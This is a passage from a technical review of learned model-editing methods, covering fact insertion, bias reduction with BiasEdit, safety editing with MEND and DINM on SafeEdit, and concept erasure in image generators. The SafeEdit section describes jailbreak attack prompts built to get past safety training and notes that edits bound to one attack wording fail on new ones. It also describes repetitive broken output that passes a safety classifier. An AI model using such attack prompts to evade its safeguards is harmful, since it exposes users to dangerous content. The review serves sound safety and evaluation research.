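The training questions account for most of the gain. In a version that edits fewer layers, going back to paraphrases cut the score on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. But the editor learned particular kinds of consequence much better than how to work out consequences in general. The researchers enlarged it from 163 million to 3.4 billion weights, more than twice the size of the base model, and raised the number of training examples from 4,000 to 30,000. This made it nearly perfect on familiar material but raised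 the score by only a tenth of a point when both parts were new. PropMEND also did some harm outside its training range, lowering accuracy on simple questions about the real-world entities from 91.1% to 85.8%.

Editors that read documents have a milder form of this weakness. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, tested Doc-to-LoRA on documents about invented companies and people. The adapted Gemma-2B correctly answered 96.7% of questions about what a document stated, but only 68% of questions that combined it with older knowledge, such as the capital of the state where an invented company has its headquarters. With the document in the prompt, accuracy on the combined questions was 74%. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) also found that models do not reliably combine knowledge from a generated adapter, the base model and the prompt to answer questions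 that take several steps.

None of these experiments removed a fact. Inserting a fact changes what follows from it, but removal has the added difficulty that the remaining facts may still imply the deleted one. If a model has learned that Ms Reyes lives above a certain bakery and has also learned the bakery's address, deleting the direct link between her name and the street achieves little. The editor would also have to remove one of those two facts, and it ought to keep the bakery's address. The model might also still answer the reverse question, "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" Meng and colleagues found that ROME, a direct method rather than a learned editor, needs two separate edits to change a fact in both directions.

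An engineer could adapt PropMEND's approach by training a removal editor on questions whose answers indirectly reveal the deleted fact. Judging by the results for new entities and relations, such an editor would probably stop the model from revealing the fact through the kinds of indirect questions that were common in its training, but not through many other kinds.

### The strength of the stored fact

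The main subject of Cheng and colleagues is what happens when a document contradicts the base model, for example by stating that the capital of the United Kingdom has moved to Birmingham. They explain failures by comparing logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let Δ_prior be the base model's logit for the stored answer minus its logit for the new one, and let Δ_adapter be the amount by which the adapter shifts this difference towards the new answer. The new answer comes out ahead when

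Δ_adapter > Δ_prior

If the stored answer is 90 times as probable as the new one, Δ_prior is ln 90, or about 4.5. If it is a million times as probable, Δ_prior is 13.8. An adapter that contributes 6 succeeds in the first case but fails in the second, even if it pushes in exactly the right direction.

Doc-to-LoRA trains its hypernetwork on documents that mostly add information, so the loss doesn't depend on how confident the base model is in a conflicting fact. Nothing in training teaches the hypernetwork to make stronger edits when that confidence is higher. Cheng and colleagues sorted 194 contradicted facts by the probability that Gemma-2B gave to the stored answer. The adapter succeeded on 68% of the quarter with the weakest stored answers and on 16% of the quarter with the strongest. With Mistral-7B, success was between 55% and 59% in the three weaker groups and 19% in the strongest, which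 contained only 16 questions.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They present as their strongest confirmation that the inequality predicted the preferred answer for all 194 questions when they measured both sides. However, the two quantities are defined so that the inequality holds exactly when the adapted model scores the new answer higher, so the prediction could not have failed. Their abstract describes the adapter's push as roughly constant, but they measured a standard deviation 1.6 times the mean, and they later narrow the claim to say that the push does not depend on the strength of the fact it opposes. They measured that strength as the base model's confidence and attribute it to how often the fact occurred in the training data, which they could not check because both models' training data is private.

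Strengthening the adapter helped, which supports the basic account. The best variant first asks the base model the question without the adapter. If the base model answers confidently, the variant doubles the adapter's strength in the third of the layers where the adapter is largest. On the best-established facts, such as the chemical formula of water, this raised Gemma-2B's success rate from 46.4% to 71%. On the quarter of facts with the strongest stored answers, it still succeeded only 47% of the time.

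The stronger edit also spread further. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma-2B's score fell from 31.5% to 20.2% after an adapter added information from documents on other subjects, although Mistral-7B's score did not fall. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a filter that switches the adapter off when a question shares no significant word with the document. A company that runs the model itself can use this filter, but it no longer works once someone merges the adapter into published weights, because the adapter can't then be switched off.

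The study only replaced facts, so applying its results to removal is an inference. If an editor removes a fact by substituting a refusal, the refusal has to outweigh the original answer, just as a new answer would. Ms Reyes's address, which appeared on a few web pages, should be fairly easy to displace. The birthplace of a head of state should be much harder, so testing an editor only on obscure facts would overstate how well it works. Even a successful edit of this kind would only suppress the fact, and if the adapter makes the refusal only slightly stronger than the original answer, a small later change to the weights could bring that answer back.

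Editors that take a gradient as input might have the same problem, because the gradient barely changes with how strongly the model holds a fact. In Ms Reyes's case, probabilities of 0.9 for the address and 0.01 for the refusal gave gradient entries of +0.9 and −0.99. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.000001 instead, the edit has to overcome a margin three times as large, but the entries change only to about +1 and −1.

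MEND's results on CounterFact are some evidence against this worry. On GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the true one in 99.1% of cases. But GPT-2 XL held those facts weakly, as the average gap between the probabilities of the true and false answers was under five percentage points. Doc-to-LoRA, without any strengthening, also succeeded on 92.8% of 500 CounterFact questions, but on only 42.5% of 40 similar questions about famous facts. The obvious remedy is to include firmly held facts among the training requests, so that an editor whose changes are too weak incurs a high loss.

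### Learning where to edit

How far an edit spreads also depends on which weights are edited, and engineers have mostly chosen these by hand. In *PropMEND*, moving the edit from the top layers, MEND's default, to the layers just below raised the score on implied facts from 41.2% to 56.7%.

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a hypernetwork to choose which weights to edit for each request. Their base models are image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The requests correct errors, such as mistaking a volleyball for a basketball, so these results concern replacement as well. The hypernetwork takes the base model's features for the misclassified picture and outputs a mask marking the rows and columns of the feed-forward matrices that may change. Ordinary gradient descent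 then changes only those weights.

To create training requests, Yang and colleagues paste a patch of one picture onto another, which usually shifts the classifier's prediction. The hypernetwork proposes a mask, five gradient steps under that mask try to restore the original prediction, and the loss is

L = KL(original prediction ‖ prediction after the edit) + λ · (size of the mask)

Unlike MEND's loss, this loss includes no unrelated inputs. It relies on the assumption that editing fewer weights will disturb the model's other behavior less. The operator can also make the mask stricter after training, which improves locality but weakens generalization to similar pictures.

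For the locality test, the researchers avoided easy pictures, much as CounterFact avoids random facts, and selected 2,071 on which the base model was close to changing its prediction. The learned masks improved locality on these pictures and gave the best trade-off between locality and generalization of all the methods compared, including fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and ROME. MEND and KnowledgeEditor had low locality on natural photographs and generalized poorly to AI-generated pictures. The training requests may explain part of that gap, because those two editors had learned to switch predictions to randomly chosen classes rather than to undo the effect of a pasted patch.

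A further experiment tested whether the choice of weights matters, apart from their number. When fewer than 1.65% of the model's weights could change, random masks performed clearly worse than learned masks of the same size, so the choice of weights matters at that scale. The learned masks also overlapped much more for two pictures with the same kind of error than for pictures with different errors.

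A small mask may suit correction better than removal, though this too is an inference. One well-placed change can be enough to produce a new answer, but removal has to change every place that stores the old one. In language models, the relevant weights seem to be widely spread. When Cheng and colleagues switched off their strengthened adapter in one third of Gemma-2B's layers at a time, success on firmly established facts fell from 71% to 52% for the early third, 41% for the middle third and 17% for the late third. In Mistral-7B, the middle third mattered most.

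## Training an editor to suppress stereotypes and unsafe answers

To train an editor against a behaviour such as stereotyping, engineers have to decide what the model should do instead and express that as a loss. Researchers have tried this with gradient-conditioned editors such as MEND. BiasEdit (2025) tries to make a language model assign equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. For SafeEdit, a benchmark from 2024, researchers trained MEND to replace unsafe answers with safe ones. Both editors did well on their own edit requests, but in both tests damage to the model can be mistaken for success.

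### Making two sentences equally likely

*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses StereoSet, a benchmark of common stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other topics. Its sentences come in threes that differ in one word. For example, "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" is the stereotype, replacing "soft" with "determined" gives the anti-stereotype, and replacing it with "fish" gives nonsense. The paper defines an unbiased model as one that assigns equal probability to the stereotype and the anti-stereotype.

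The editor follows MEND's design, with a more economical training method from its successor MALMEN. It takes the gradient of a debiasing loss and outputs a weight change, and training then scores the edited model with the same loss:

L_debias = KL(P̃(x_stereo) ‖ P̃(x_anti)) + KL(P̃(x_anti) ‖ P̃(x_stereo))

P̃(x) is the edited model's probability for a sentence, measured as the average log probability of the sentence's tokens. The loss adds the KL divergence in both directions, because the divergence is asymmetric, so neither sentence serves as the target. A loss that only rewarded the anti-stereotype could leave the model with the opposite bias.

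A retention loss compares the nonsense sentence before and after the edit:

L_retain = KL(P(x_nonsense) ‖ P̃(x_nonsense))

The editor minimises L_debias + λ · L_retain, with λ between 1 and 5. Neither term fixes how probable the two meaningful sentences should be, as long as they are equal. Suppose the model gives these average log probabilities, where numbers closer to zero mean more probable sentences:

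| Sentence | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls tend to be more soft than boys | −4.0 | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Girls tend to be more determined than boys | −4.4 | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Girls tend to be more fish than boys | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

Both edits reduce both losses to zero, but after edit B the nonsense sentence is the most probable of the three.

StereoSet's language modelling score is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a nonsense one, so random choice would give 50. When Xu and colleagues trained the editor without the retention loss, GPT2-medium's score on gender sentences fell by 52.36 points, from 93.39 to about 41. Its scores on race and religion fell to about 32 and 29. All three are below chance, so the edited model usually preferred nonsense. With the retention loss, the scores dropped by only 8.82 points on gender, 5.12 on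 race and 1.92 on religion. Gemma-2b lost between 28 and 62 points without the retention loss and about 5 with it. In all these cases, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype was within nine points of the ideal 50, so the damage could not have been detected from that share alone. Xu and colleagues ran this ablation only on their two smaller models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, use a loss that keeps the anti-stereotyped sentences probable. Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains a low-rank adapter on the base model directly and has no editor network. On stereotyped sentences it minimises

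L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p / p₀))

where p is the current probability, p₀ the original one, β a constant and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once p is far below p₀, this loss is almost flat. The push therefore fades, unlike in gradient ascent. A second term is the ordinary training loss on anti-stereotyped sentences, and a third is a KL penalty on unrelated text. When they left out the term for anti-stereotyped sentences, GPT2-large's language modelling score after 1,000 steps was 57.72 instead of 92.95.

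The forgetting and anti-stereotype terms both push the model towards the anti-stereotype, so this loss can leave the model preferring anti-stereotypes, which BiasEdit's symmetric loss should not do. Liu and colleagues therefore mix anti-stereotyped sentences into the forget set, and swap the forget and retain sets for any type of bias whose score drops below 50. An engineer could probably combine the two approaches by adding a penalty to BiasEdit's loss for any change in the pair's average probability.

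### BiasEdit on four models

BiasEdit changes the second feed-forward matrix in a few layers near the output: the last three layers of GPT2-medium and Mistral-7B, the last two of Llama3-8B and the second-to-last of Gemma-2b. Xu and colleagues chose these layers after tracing where the bias arises. They added noise to words such as "girls", which shrinks the gap between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which restored the gap. In GPT2-medium, the feed-forward blocks of the lower layers had the most influence, although some upper layers also mattered. But editing the first three layers damaged language modelling far more than editing the last three, especially in Mistral and Llama3. An edit near the output may therefore suppress an association without removing it from the lower layers.

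Training an editor to reduce gender bias in Mistral-7B took about five hours on one graphics processor, while an older method, SentenceDebias, needed more than two days just to compute the direction in the model's activations that represents gender bias. One editor can also reduce gender, racial and religious bias together about as well as three separate editors.

In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. The last column gives the change in the language modelling score for each type of bias.

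| Base model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language modelling (gender / race / religion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 65.58 → 49.42 | 61.63 → 56.34 | 62.57 → 53.55 | −8.82 / −5.12 / −1.92 |
| Gemma-2b | 69.25 → 48.59 | 64.21 → 55.86 | 62.39 → 47.36 | −4.78 / −4.35 / −5.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.19 → 46.24 | 64.97 → 51.46 | 56.09 → 50.42 | −8.81 / −8.59 / −0.03 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.25 → 49.18 | 65.01 → 53.51 | 60.87 → 51.13 | −13.42 / −11.77 / −10.02 |

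The stereotype scores improved in every case, mostly by much more than with the four older methods in the comparison. Xu and colleagues also claim "little to no impact" on language modelling, but the last column contradicts this. Llama3-8B ranked nonsense above a meaningful sentence in about 4% of comparisons before the gender edit and about 18% after it. The claim is more reasonable relative to Self-Debias, which works through prompts and lowered the same model's language modelling score by 40 points. SentenceDebias lowered that score by only 0.22 points, but it also did little to reduce the bias, bringing the gender score down to 68.55.

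Three general benchmarks show less harm. Llama3-8B's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 70% to 65.18%, and the other eleven results changed by less than two points. This is similar to MEND's results on CounterFact, where tests on random questions did not detect damage to neighbouring facts. The language modelling score uses sentences about the same social groups as the edit, so it is more likely to reveal damage than a benchmark of science questions.

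The stereotype score reflects which sentence in each pair is more probable but not by how much, so an edit can change the score considerably by reversing many slight preferences. A model with a strong stereotyped preference in half the pairs and a strong opposite preference in the other half also scores 50, the same as an unbiased model. The average gap between the two log probabilities, which Xu and colleagues use in their tracing experiment, would be a stricter measure.

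The test procedure also favours the editor. At test time, the editor receives a batch of test sentences as its edit request, so the edited model is tested on the same sentences used to edit it, although the editor didn't see them in training. The same applies to results on CrowS-Pairs, another collection of stereotypes, where Llama3-8B's gender score fell from 62.50 to 52.39. These results show that the trained editor can handle new requests, but not that one edit makes the model fair on sentences outside the request, which a company releasing an edited model would want.

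Xu and colleagues tested BiasEdit on synonyms by replacing words such as "soft" with alternatives from a dictionary database. They concluded that it generally removes bias from related wordings too. Of the twelve scores, eight moved closer to the neutral value of 50, one stayed the same and three moved away. Those three included Mistral-7B's gender score, which rose from 48.20 to 58.17, and its religion score, which rose from 53.54 to 58.17.

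The synonym test can't support a strong conclusion either way, because the unedited models were already within five points of 50 in eight of the twelve cases. Mistral-7B scored 70.19 on the original gender sentences before editing, so switching to synonyms alone removed most of its measured stereotype. The other four scores all improved, which is some evidence that the edit generalizes. But the table may contain errors, because Llama3-8B's three edited scores on synonyms match its scores on the original sentences to within 0.01, which is unlikely if they come from different sentences.

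### Tests of BiasEdit by other teams

Liu and colleagues ran BiasEdit's published code on StereoSet, this time including stereotypes about professions. It reduced the overall stereotype score to 45.93 on Mistral-7B and 45.2 on Llama3-8B, overshooting on both. Their table lists language modelling losses of 13.56 points for Mistral-7B and 26.07 for Llama3-8B. These two losses are probably swapped, because the table's combined scores, which are calculated from the stereotype and language modelling scores, are only correct if they are switched back. With that correction, Llama3-8B lost 13.56 points, close to the original result, but Mistral-7B lost 26.07, about three times as much as Xu and colleagues measured. BiasUnlearn lowered neither model's language modelling score by more than 1.42 points.

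*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested whether reducing one bias affects others. It applied BiasEdit and three methods that don't change the weights to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each test item was a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" followed by a stereotyped or anti-stereotyped statement. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the intended bias in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the best of the other methods. But its effects varied the most, and any decrease counted as a success, even if the score fell far below 50.

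The side effects on other biases were sometimes helpful. BiasEdit produced the study's three largest improvements of this kind, though in one case the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Across all four methods, a combined measure of fairness and language modelling got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on biases that the edit did not target. Chand and colleagues suggest that models don't store gender, race and religion separately. That would make locality hard to achieve, and BiasEdit isn't trained for it, because the retention term in its loss only covers nonsense sentences.

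All StereoSet results warrant some caution. Chand and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the dataset contains spelling and grammar errors, that it reflects modern English-speaking cultures, and that some of its supposed stereotypes are harmless. They had only 78 pairs of sentences about religion, so a changed preference on one pair moves the religion score by more than a point.

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven existing methods, including BiasEdit, on larger models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B) and other benchmarks. BiasEdit was one of the strongest, but on every model it ranked below a method in which the model answers, checks its own answer for stereotypes and revises it. This method leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires a second round of generation for each answer, and anyone who runs the published model can skip the revision.

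### Replacing unsafe answers with safe ones

The desired behaviour is easier to state with SafeEdit, because the model should refuse. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 540 harmful questions in nine categories, such as illegal activities and privacy violations. They placed the questions in attack prompts, texts designed to get past a model's safety training. One sets a scene in which a villain explains his plan step by step. GPT-4 also wrote a safe answer for each combination of question and attack prompt.

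Wang and colleagues trained MEND on 4,050 of these examples, using the safe answer as the new answer. The results therefore concern replacing unsafe answers, and the method does not require the model to lose the dangerous information. For each test case, the trained editor took one attack with its safe answer and produced one edit. A classifier then judged the edited model's responses to the same attack and to variations on it. The base models were LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both from 2023. The table gives the percentage of responses that the classifier judged safe and includes DINM, a method from the same paper.

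| Test input | LLaMA2, unedited | LLaMA2, MEND | LLaMA2, DINM | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, MEND | Mistral, DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question and attack prompt | 44.44 | 92.88 | 96.02 | 41.33 | 88.74 | 95.41 |
| Question without attack prompt | 84.30 | 87.05 | 95.58 | 50.00 | 70.66 | 99.19 |
| New question, same attack prompt | 46.59 | 88.99 | 96.55 | 43.26 | 80.96 | 99.56 |
| Same question, new attack prompt | 22.00 | 42.92 | 77.28 | 47.22 | 56.41 | 95.00 |
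| New question and new attack prompt | 21.15 | 30.93 | 77.54 | 48.70 | 56.44 | 93.59 |

MEND's edits generalized well to new questions in the same attack prompt, where they raised LLaMA2's safe responses by 42 points. The gain was 21 points for the same question in a new attack prompt, and 10 when both were new. On Mistral, the three gains were 38, 9 and 8 points. The edits seem to have tied the refusal mainly to the wording of the attack prompt, much as MEND's edits on CounterFact probably depended on the question template. An attack prompt is usually much longer than the question inside it, so it contributes most of the tokens from which MEND computes its update. An attacker can easily switch prompts, so the last row of the table matters most in practice.

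MEND, the trained editor, wasn't clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one layer on the single example did better than MEND in all five tests on LLaMA2, including the hardest (38.81% against 30.93%), but MEND did better in all five on Mistral.

DINM needs no editor network. It runs the base model on the safe and unsafe answers to one attack and selects the layer where the two internal states differ most:

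layer = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

Ten steps of gradient descent then change only the second feed-forward matrix in that layer. The loss is

L = c · (−log P̃(safe answer | attack)) + KL(P̃(· | ordinary request) ‖ P(· | ordinary request))

with c = 0.1. It therefore resembles MEND's training loss, but DINM minimises it afresh for each request. The selected layer was the last of 32 in every test case with Mistral, and the 29th in 85% of cases with LLaMA2. Tuning a randomly chosen layer worked much worse, with 60.07% safe responses on LLaMA2 and 62.07% on Mistral when both the question and the attack prompt were new.

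DINM's lead over MEND is partly due to a prompt. DINM adds a sentence to every user message, telling the model to answer if the request is reasonable. With no change to the weights, this sentence raised the share of safe responses in the hardest test to 55.33% on LLaMA2 and 74.81% on Mistral. Without the sentence, DINM reached 52.17% and 60.60%. MEND apparently ran without it too, so these are the fairer figures to compare with MEND's 30.93% and 56.44%. DINM is still ahead, but by only about four points on Mistral.

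Wang and colleagues also argue that DINM partly erases the source of unsafe answers, whereas ordinary safety training steers the model's activity around it. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's internal states, then measured how similar its weights were to those of the selected layer. DINM reduced the similarity by 2.72%, while two standard kinds of safety training hardly changed it. Such a small reduction is weak evidence of removal, and they call the mechanism hypothetical.

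MEND did less harm to general abilities than DINM. Mistral scored 51.24% on trivia questions before editing, 54.78% after one edit with MEND, and 47.53% after one edit with DINM. Part of DINM's loss came from needless refusals. For example, when asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the DINM-edited model output an apology and a statement that it had no opinions.

### Broken output that passes as safe

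SafeEdit's classifier agrees with human judges about 97% of the time, but it only checks whether a response is harmful, so a model that answers every question with "Car. Car. Car." would get a perfect score. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pseudo-detoxification and finds it is common.

Dong and colleagues edited six open models with DINM, using 50 SafeEdit cases, and added a program that detects extreme repetition. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B now produced little except repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition. When they varied the learning rate and the number of steps, stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe responses and more repetition. A likely reason is that a large change near the output raises the probability of the same few tokens in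 almost any context, including right after the model has produced one of them.

This doesn't prove that DINM's high score on Mistral in the original study came from repetition. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005, which Wang and colleagues had used for LLaMA2, but for Mistral Wang and colleagues used a rate 50 times lower. Still, the examples Wang and colleagues give from the edited Mistral include a response that only repeats a sentence about the legal consequences of selling stolen goods. They marked it as safe, though they acknowledge the repetition as a problem.

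Dong and colleagues recommend counting repetitive responses as failures along with unsafe ones, and choosing the strength of the edit based on that total. With settings chosen this way, DINM still worked on Qwen2-7B, where it reduced the number of unsafe responses from 84 to 7 across 100 English attacks. FT-M, which fine-tunes only one layer, reduced it to 31. Human annotators agreed with the automatic safety judgements in at least 95% of cases.

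The improvement was fragile in other ways. When Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in sequence to the same model, failures fell steadily only for Llama2-7B. In three other models the edits led to severe repetition, in Ministral-8B they interfered with each other, and in Qwen2-7B results got worse after the eighth edit. Edits made in English also mostly failed to protect against the same attacks in other languages. Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the exception, as its unsafe responses to Chinese attacks fell from 86 to 3.

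The study tested only DINM and FT-M, neither of which is a learned editor. Dong and colleagues left out MEND because its auxiliary network would have needed a lot of training data in several languages and their computing budget was limited. MEND's safe responses on SafeEdit therefore still need to be checked for repetition. Wang and colleagues did measure fluency, scored by the variety of short word sequences, which falls when text repeats itself. On Mistral, fluency fell from 5.34 to 4.42 with MEND and to 4.58 with DINM. Some of the 88.74% of responses that passed as safe after a MEND edit may have been broken text, although short, similar refusals could also lower the fluency score.

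## Generating a removal adapter from the name of a concept

BiasEdit and MEND compute a gradient from example sentences or answers before making an edit. UnHype, which Wójcik and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needs only text. Its hypernetwork takes the prompt a user types into an image generator and outputs a low-rank adapter for that prompt. If the prompt names a forbidden concept, the adapter steers the picture towards something else. Otherwise the adapter should be close to zero. This works well for concepts on the training list, but there is little evidence that it works for others. The generator's own weights also stay the same, so they still contain the forbidden concepts.

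### How an image generator uses a prompt

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this for perhaps 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the main base model in the UnHype experiments, works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

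A text encoder called CLIP converts the prompt into vectors. These enter the network through its cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture draws on the words that matter for it. UnHype's adapters change the weights of these layers. At every step, Stable Diffusion also predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = (1 + w) · ε(prompt) − w · ε(empty prompt)

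A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

### Training without finished adapters

The obvious way to train such a hypernetwork is to have it copy finished adapters. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 concepts in *HyperErase*. For each concept, they ran ESD, an older method that fine-tunes the generator to avoid one concept, and kept 50 snapshots of the resulting adapter. They then trained the hypernetwork to output these adapters from text.

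The computing time grows with the number of concepts. *HyperNet Fields* (Hedlin, Hayat and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HyperDreamBooth, a hypernetwork that adapts an image generator to a particular person's face. Its training set contained 15,000 finished sets of weights, which took five minutes each to produce, or about 50 days in total on one graphics processor.

Copying also has a statistical problem, because many different adapters can erase the same concept. A hypernetwork that minimises its squared error against all of them learns their average, which is usually too weak. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the originals have length 1. Sun and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the output. On a set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found 621 exposed body parts in the unmodified generator's images and 357 after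 ESD, the hypernetwork's teacher. The hypernetwork left 464 without their corrections and 359 with them, so the corrected version did about as well as ESD, though both left more than half of the exposed body parts.

Hedlin and colleagues avoid finished weights by having the hypernetwork learn the whole path of optimisation. It takes a second input, s, and its output H(c, s) should be the adapter that ordinary training on concept c would reach after s steps. Ordinary training gets from one step to the next by a gradient step of size η, so a correct path must satisfy

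H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s) = −η ∇L(H(c, s))

The path's starting point is fixed, and engineers can compute both sides from the hypernetwork's current output without knowing where the path ends. Each round of training picks a random concept and a random s, measures the mismatch between the two sides, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce it.

For example, suppose the adapter is a single number that starts at 0, the loss is (θ − 3)²/2 and η is 0.1. The correct path runs 0, 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and so on towards 3. The hypernetwork never receives the number 3 and learns only that the next step from 0 is 0.3, the next step from 0.3 is 0.27, and so on. If every predicted step were 0.01 too large, the path would settle at 3.1, because overshooting changes the gradient at the next point and makes the following steps smaller. Without this correction, the error would reach 3 after 300 steps. The loss of a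 real diffusion model has a much more complicated shape, so the correction may be weaker there.

Hedlin and colleagues estimate that this saves about three quarters of the usual training computation. They also mention training through the edited model's own loss, as MEND does, but later designers often preferred to train hypernetworks to copy finished weights because training was more stable. Wójcik and colleagues tested different adapter sizes, loss weights and substitute concepts, but they did not compare path matching with MEND's approach, so it is unclear how much path matching contributes to UnHype's success.

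### The two losses

To use this method for removal, UnHype needs a loss that measures forgetting. For each forbidden concept c, the engineers choose a substitute m, such as a forest for a cat. The unmodified generator predicts the noise for both, and the target is

ε_target = ε(m) − γ · (ε(c) − ε(m))

If the prediction at one point of the picture is 0.8 for the cat and 0.2 for the forest, and γ is 0.5, the target is −0.1. This lies beyond the forest, on the side away from the cat. The forgetting loss, L_forget, is the squared difference between this target and what the adapted generator predicts for "a cat". The removal loss then compares the hypernetwork's step with a gradient step on L_forget:

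L_remove = ‖H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s) + η ∇L_forget‖²

For a permitted concept k, a retention loss holds the adapter at its starting point, where it has no effect:

L_retain = ‖H(k, s) − H(k, 0)‖²

The hypernetwork minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Unlike MEND's locality term, the retention loss compares adapter weights rather than outputs. This saves compute because training doesn't require running the generator on permitted concepts.

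When a user enters a prompt, the hypernetwork takes the prompt's CLIP embedding, with s set to the end of the path, and outputs the adapter in one pass before the first denoising step. This adds less than 6% to the time needed to generate an image. In Stable Diffusion, the adapter applies only to the prediction made with the prompt, and the prediction made with an empty prompt uses the original weights. Flux, a newer generator that Wójcik and colleagues also tested, usually makes no separate empty-prompt prediction, so the adapter applies to every prediction.

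### Objects, nudity and celebrities

In the first experiment, Wójcik and colleagues trained three separate hypernetworks to erase airplanes, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion. They then used a classifier to check pictures generated for the erased class, three synonyms for it, and nine other classes. The best baseline was *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trains one adapter per concept and fuses them all into the generator's weights.

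| Erased class and method | Erased class recognised (%) | Synonyms recognised (%) | Other classes recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, unmodified | 96.06 | 95.08 | 98.92 |
| Airplane, MACE | 9.06 | 10.03 | 95.39 |
| Airplane, UnHype | 6.07 | 8.59 | 98.71 |
| Ship, unmodified | 98.64 | 64.16 | 98.63 |
| Ship, MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |
| Ship, UnHype | 5.30 | 2.47 | 91.30 |
| Bird, unmodified | 99.72 | 95.45 | 98.51 |
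| Bird, MACE | 9.88 | 15.48 | 97.45 |
| Bird, UnHype | 8.46 | 11.94 | 98.59 |

UnHype erased all three classes more thoroughly than MACE, and erasing airplanes or birds barely affected the other classes. But erasing "ship" lowered accuracy on the other classes by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 1.3 for MACE. Wójcik and colleagues don't break this average down by class, so UnHype may have slightly damaged all nine or ruined most pictures of one. UnHype still gets a better combined score than MACE for ships because its gain on synonyms outweighs this loss.

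The nudity experiment used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The detector found 743 exposed body parts in pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion and 8 with UnHype. The closest baselines were STEREO with 9 and SAeUron with 18, while MACE left 111. With UnHype, pictures generated from everyday captions matched those captions about as well as before. These counts are comparable only within one study, since Sun and colleagues counted 621 for the same unmodified model and prompts.

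On Flux, nudity detections fell from 605 to 32, compared with 173 for the best baseline. But the training list for Flux included "belly", "feet", "breasts" and "genitalia", which are all categories the detector counts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on those categories. The list also replaced "feet" with "shoes or fully covered footwear", although most operators would not consider bare feet nudity.

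UnHype also resisted adversarial prompts, written to bring the erased nudity back, at least as well as nearly all the baselines.

The celebrity experiment is the strongest evidence that one hypernetwork can handle many concepts. Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities together and tested five kinds of prompt, including portraits, sketches and official photographs. A face recogniser identified the erased celebrities in 0.46% of pictures, compared with 3.52% for MACE and 5.11% for TRCE, another recent method. It recognised 100 other celebrities, who had not been erased, in 86.35% of pictures, compared with 81.81% for MACE and 85.32% for TRCE.

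UnHype beat both methods on both measures, but its locality was far from perfect. Lu and colleagues had selected these 200 people because the recogniser identified more than 99% of their portraits from the unmodified generator, so UnHype spoiled roughly one in eight pictures of people it should have left alone. It is unclear whether the 100 preserved names served as permitted concepts during training. If they did, the damage to other celebrities could be greater.

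### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Everyday captions are about as weak a test of locality as random questions are for language models. Wójcik and colleagues therefore added a harder test with five groups of similar classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of boat. In each group they erased two classes and tried to keep three. Afterwards, a classifier recognised 9% of pictures of the erased classes and 83.3% of pictures of the kept ones. With UCE, an older method that edits weights using a formula, it recognised 2.9% of the erased classes but only 5.6% of the kept ones.

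Some kept classes had large losses that the average does not reflect. Erasing golden retrievers and Labrador retrievers cut recognition of the Chesapeake Bay retriever from 93.3% to 16%. Recognition of the Egyptian cat fell from 95% to 46.5%, and of the rugby ball from 92.5% to 50.5%. Other kept classes offset these losses by scoring higher than with the unmodified generator, with the German shepherd rising from 78.3% to 100%. Erasing retrievers should not improve pictures of German shepherds, but the figures for the unmodified generator come from another paper, so the test conditions may have differed.

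Some failures seem to depend on the wording of the prompt. When used to remove nudity, UnHype also altered some pictures of "nude" lipstick and of a naked mole rat. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that keywords partly drive the suppression. The hypernetwork receives only the text embedding, so it can't check whether the picture would have contained a naked person.

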